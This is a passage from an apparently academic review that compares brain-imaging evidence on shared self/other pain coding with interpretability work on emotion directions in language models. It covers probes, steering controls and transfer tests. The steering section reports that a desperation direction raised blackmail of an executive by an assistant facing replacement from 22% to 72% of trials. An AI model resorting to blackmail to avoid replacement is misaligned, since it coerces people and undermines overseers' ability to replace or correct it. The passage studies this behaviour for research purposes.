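In the couples experiment, the self condition was easy to define because the electrode was on the woman's own hand. A conversation has no such physical marker, and Sofroniew and colleagues define their conditions by whose turn it is, which is easy to check. But their present-speaker directions resembled the directions from the stories, which are about invented characters. The present-speaker directions therefore seem to represent the emotion most relevant to the next few words, whoever has it, and not specifically the model's own.

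Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, come closer to comparing felt and observed pain. They extracted a direction for pain from each of 25 models, using sentences about painful situations and a range of controls. Then they gave the models conversations in which the user either mistreated the model, for example by insulting or gaslighting it, or described their own suffering. Scores on the pain direction averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean for mistreatment, 0.35 below it for neutral conversations, and 0.60 below it for the user's suffering. Scores on the fear direction were instead higher for the user's suffering than for mistreatment.

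Tagliabue and colleagues read the activations just before the reply, where the model, the assistant and the next speaker are all the same, so their results don't establish that the models distinguish their own pain from the user's. The result was nearly the same when they swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to reply. It also barely changed when the insulted party was a nurse, a talking dog or a talking teapot. The researchers can't tell whether the models took on these identities, but they consider the results consistent with a direction that follows the position of whoever replies next.

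The Anthropic study therefore meets the first requirement for a claim about speakers, but not for one about the model itself. Any paper that reports "self–other" coding should specify whether the self is the network, the assistant character or the current speaker, because a result for one may not apply to the others.

### Accuracy and transfer

Krishnan's team could not learn much from failed transfer in the midcingulate, because their predictor for observed pain did no better than chance there even on observed pain. This is less of a problem with language models, since a probe can be trained on thousands of texts without scanner noise. But high accuracy is still easy to overrate. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained probes to recognise ten emotions in short descriptions of people's experiences. The best probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared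 with 10% by chance. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, reached 54.6%, so most of the probe's success could have come from the vocabulary.

The Anthropic team bases its case for two representations on the angles between directions and on steering, not on how accurately probes read emotions in new dialogues. The angles still give some information about transfer, because each direction is a difference between average activations. The average score of the other speaker's fear on the present-speaker probe therefore depends on the angle between the two directions. At a right angle the score is zero, and the probe can't distinguish the other speaker's fear from an average emotion. This makes the angle better evidence of distinct codes than the near-zero correlation between the weights of two pain signatures. This is an inference from the team's method, and it applies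 only to probes built this way. A probe trained the way the brain predictors were might still transfer.

Some exceptions also don't show up in the average angle. Sofroniew and colleagues picked six emotions for which steering had clear effects and looked for the present-speaker directions closest to each emotion's other-speaker direction. The table gives the three closest for each, with their cosine similarities.

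| The other speaker is | Closest present-speaker directions |
|---|---|
| Angry | sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) |
| Afraid | valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) |
| Nervous | impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.32), irritated (0.30) |
| Proud | amazed (0.29), surprised (0.29), thankful (0.27) |
| Loving | grief-stricken (0.30), heartbroken (0.26), overwhelmed (0.23) |
| Happy | astonished (0.30), disgusted (0.29), horrified (0.27) |

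Most of these look like reactions to the other person's emotion. A classifier trained on the present speaker and then applied to an angry conversation partner would tend to label the partner "sorry". Fear is a partial exception, because "afraid" is also among the six closest directions to the other speaker's fear, at 0.21. The team suggests this might reflect emotional contagion alongside a protective response.

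If the model represented another's emotion with the same code it uses for the speaker's own, pleasant emotions in one speaker should accompany pleasant emotions in the other. Across all 171 emotions, the correlation was only 0.07 for valence and −0.47 for arousal, so an agitated speaker tended to be paired with a calmer one. This looks more like people balancing each other in conversation than like simulation of another's emotion.

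The dialogues may explain part of this pattern. The experimenters assigned the two emotions at random, but Claude wrote the dialogues, and it may have followed the instructions better when the two emotions went together naturally. An angry user and an apologetic assistant are easier to write than an angry user and a jubilant assistant. The other-speaker direction for anger would then pick up apologies in the text. The team acknowledges this problem. One remedy would be to rate both speakers' emotions in the finished dialogues and use only a balanced set.

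The choice of layer could also hide transfer, much as the choice of voxels can in the brain. The Anthropic team mostly used one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In Gemma, van der Ben and colleagues found a strong link with valence in the first half of the network, but with one set of stories it then fell almost to zero. In Apertus, the link appeared only in the second half. A convincing test of transfer would cover many layers and correct for the number of comparisons.

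### Words, topics, valence and arousal

A predictor trained on pain can also respond to disgust, as the 2016 experiment on shocks and bitter liquids showed. A pain probe in a language model could likewise respond to states other than pain, and it could even more easily respond just to emotion words in the text.

The Anthropic team controlled for words and topics fairly well. The instructions for the stories and dialogues banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and every emotion appeared with the same 100 topics. The researchers also removed the main patterns of activity found in emotionally neutral dialogues.

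A separate check varied only the dose in a message from a user who felt great after taking a painkiller and wanted more. Activity along the "terrified" direction increased when the dose was dangerous. Emotional vocabulary can hardly explain the increase, because only one digit changed. But the user was not terrified, so the direction was responding to the danger and not to the user's feelings. It was similarly unclear whether the neurons in rats that responded to another rat's shocks were responding to danger or to the other rat's pain.

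Any claim about shared coding of particular emotions has to rule out valence and arousal as explanations. These roughly correspond to the two main axes in Claude's emotion directions, which together account for 41% of the differences between emotions. Even if probes had transferred between speakers, they might have detected only that someone was upset. A better test would be to train a probe to distinguish the present speaker's fear from that speaker's anger, then test it on the other speaker's fear and anger. Both emotions are unpleasant and intense, so success would require information more specific than valence and arousal. With 171 emotions, researchers could run many such comparisons.

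Such tests need suitable texts as well as suitable emotions. In both models that van der Ben's team examined, the link between emotion directions and arousal was more than twice as strong with stories written by Gemma as with stories written by Apertus. A difference between "self" and "other" could therefore arise because the stories in one condition convey arousal better.

The average that researchers subtract matters just as much. Tagliabue's team first built their pain direction by subtracting an average that included sentences about fear, and its cosine similarity with the fear direction was 0.12. When they built both directions by subtracting only neutral sentences, the similarity rose to 0.58. The Anthropic team subtracted the average over all emotions, which removes anything common to the whole set. The model could therefore use the same general code for "someone is having an emotion"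 for both speakers, and the nearly orthogonal directions would not reveal it.

Conversations about self and other can also differ in content. In Tagliabue and colleagues' conversations, the mistreatment of the model was largely hostility and pressure, while the user's suffering included grief and kidney stones. To separate the target from the wording, they rewrote some of the insults so that users aimed them at themselves. Scores on the pain direction then rose only about half as far above those for neutral conversations. The target of the insult evidently matters, but much of the effect may come from the insulting words.

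### New wording and new tasks

Zhou's predictor for injured limbs did much worse on pictures of pained faces, which it had not been trained on. The present-speaker and other-speaker directions in Claude have passed a modest test of generalization. The team found much the same directions when it renamed the speakers or presented the dialogue as a story, but the dialogues came from the same model and used the same list of topics.

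Another of the Anthropic team's experiments shows why that isn't enough. The team trained a probe to track a character's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the character hid it or talked about something else. The training data covered 15 emotions in five kinds of dialogue. On held-out examples of the same five kinds, the probe's accuracy was between 39% and 83%, far above the 7% expected by chance. But in a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little recognisable emotional content. The team concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

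A claim of shared coding should therefore hold up in tests on conversations written by people and on tasks that do not ask about feelings. For example, if a probe for the assistant's own fear also detects a user's fear in a request to debug code, the shared part is unlikely to come from the way a model writes emotional scenes.

### Changing one representation and measuring the other

Steering a model can affect many things at once, a weakness it shares with giving people a placebo painkiller. Adding anything to the activations disturbs them, so researchers need to compare the effects of steering with those of a random disturbance of the same size.

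In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for eight emotions in two small models and removed the corresponding part of the activations while the models classified tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points in one model and 9.7 in the other. Removing a random part with the same number of dimensions lowered accuracy by less than one point.

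That comparison was unfair because removing the emotion directions had changed the activations 6 times as much as the random removal in one model and 23 times as much in the other. The team therefore weakened the emotion removal until both removals changed the activations by the same amount. The emotion removal still did more damage, but only by 2.4 and 1.1 points. On sentences from film reviews, the extra damage was smaller and never significant after correction for the number of tests.

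Khan and colleagues also found that the emotion directions contained more than half of the direction that separated positive from negative tweets. Removing the emotion directions may have harmed the classification because it removed sentiment in general. Removing random directions is a weak control because most of them have nothing to do with the text's meaning. A stricter control would remove the same amount of other meaningful information, such as the topic.

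A size-matched control can also overturn an interpretation. Tagliabue's team steered a model with the pain direction and gave it a button that supposedly relieved pain. After the first press, the model pressed again 58 percentage points more often if the steering continued than if it stopped. With a random direction of the same size, the gap was 52 points, so the repeated pressing had almost nothing to do with pain, even though it looked like an attempt to get relief.

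None of these experiments tests whether self and other share a code. To test this, researchers could weaken the direction for the present speaker's fear and measure how well the model still recognises fear in the other speaker. They would compare any drop in recognition with the effects of equally large random changes and of weakening a different emotion, such as anger. Then they would repeat the experiment with the speakers' roles swapped.

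The Anthropic team steered the model with both sets of directions after a neutral greeting, and the sample replies are consistent with two representations. With the present-speaker direction for fear, the model produced a plea for help. With the other-speaker direction, it told the user they were safe. Some replies were incoherent, and the team compared the steered replies with an unsteered reply but not with replies under random steering. More importantly, the experiment does not show whether changing one representation affects the other.

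Their evidence is much better for the other kind of sharing, a common code for the assistant and fictional characters. The team derived a direction for desperation from stories about characters, then added it to an earlier version of Claude in a scenario where an assistant is about to be replaced and has compromising information about an executive. This increased blackmail from 22% to 72% of trials, while adding the direction for calm reduced it to zero. General disruption probably doesn't explain the increase, because the directions for happiness and sadness both made blackmail less common. So a representation derived from descriptions of characters can change what the assistant does. The brain studies have no close equivalent, because nobody can inject the pattern for observed pain into a person's insula.

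### Keeping self and other apart

A model that confused its own emotions with the user's could pass every transfer test. Under de Vignemont and Singer's definition of empathy, quoted in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this confusion would be closer to the emotional contagion seen in rats than to empathy.

After training their models to reduce the difference between self and other, Carauleanu's team checked whether the models could still tell the two apart. In the test, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to report where Bob thought it was. Accuracy stayed at 100% in two models and fell to 95% in the third. The test is a sensible safeguard, but it covers only beliefs about an object, so a model could pass it and still mix up who is frightened.

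The Anthropic results show that the model can connect an emotion to the right person even when it uses the same set of directions for both people. In eight conversations where the user's feeling clearly differed from the tone of a suitable reply, the emotional activity at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with the activity just before the reply. In other texts, two people had different emotions. When the text later referred back to one of them, activity for that person's emotion increased again, while activity for the other's stayed low.

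Separate representations also complicate one measure of empathy. Bollepally and colleagues compared users' messages and a model's replies with the direction for the user's emotion. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.24 in the messages to 0.13 in the replies, and it fell most when users were furious. They interpret this as a partial loss of emotional alignment. But a good reply to a furious user is rarely furious. If their model has other-speaker directions like Claude's, it might still represent the user's anger well while replying, but along directions their measurement would miss.

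### Where the comparison with the brain strains

Researchers can read a model's activations exactly, without relying on blood flow or voxels. They can rerun the same text with one word changed, or remove a direction from the activations and then restore it. When a well-designed probe fails to transfer in a model, noise is a much less likely explanation than in an imaging study of 28 people.

The strongest evidence for shared coding in animals came from single neurons that responded both to a rat's own pain and to another's. In language models, information about emotions seems to be spread over many numbers at once. When Bollepally's team trained a probe that ignored most of the activations, accuracy fell only from 63.6% to 60.9%. Comparing directions in the activations would therefore be more informative than looking for individual units that respond in both conditions.

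The greater difficulty is that a model has no painful stimulus. Heat on a person's forearm hurts whether or not anyone describes it, so researchers know what counts as first-hand pain before they begin the analysis. A model receives only text or other data, and researchers have to decide which inputs count as something bad happening to it. An insult is a reasonable candidate, but treating it as the counterpart of a burn assumes part of what the experiment is supposed to test. Using a sentence in which the assistant reports pain doesn't solve the problem, because the model could have learned to produce it from human descriptions of pain.

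What counts as the self can also change during a conversation with a language model. A woman in a scanner remains the same person when her partner gets the shock, but in Claude the directions for the present speaker switch between the user and the assistant with every turn. If one direction represents both the user's fear and the assistant's, this may look like empathy but come from a general method for predicting what any frightened speaker will say next. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the finding that the same directions work for "Person 1" and "Person 2". If it is correct, the assistant and the user share directions because of how language models handle characters, and neither needs to simulate the other.

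Passing all seven tests would not show that a model has feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results do not imply subjective experience. In people, a shared code would link the response to another person's pain with a state known to hurt, because participants can say that the heat was painful and there is good independent reason to believe them. In a model, it would link two representations without any comparable reason to think that either is felt.
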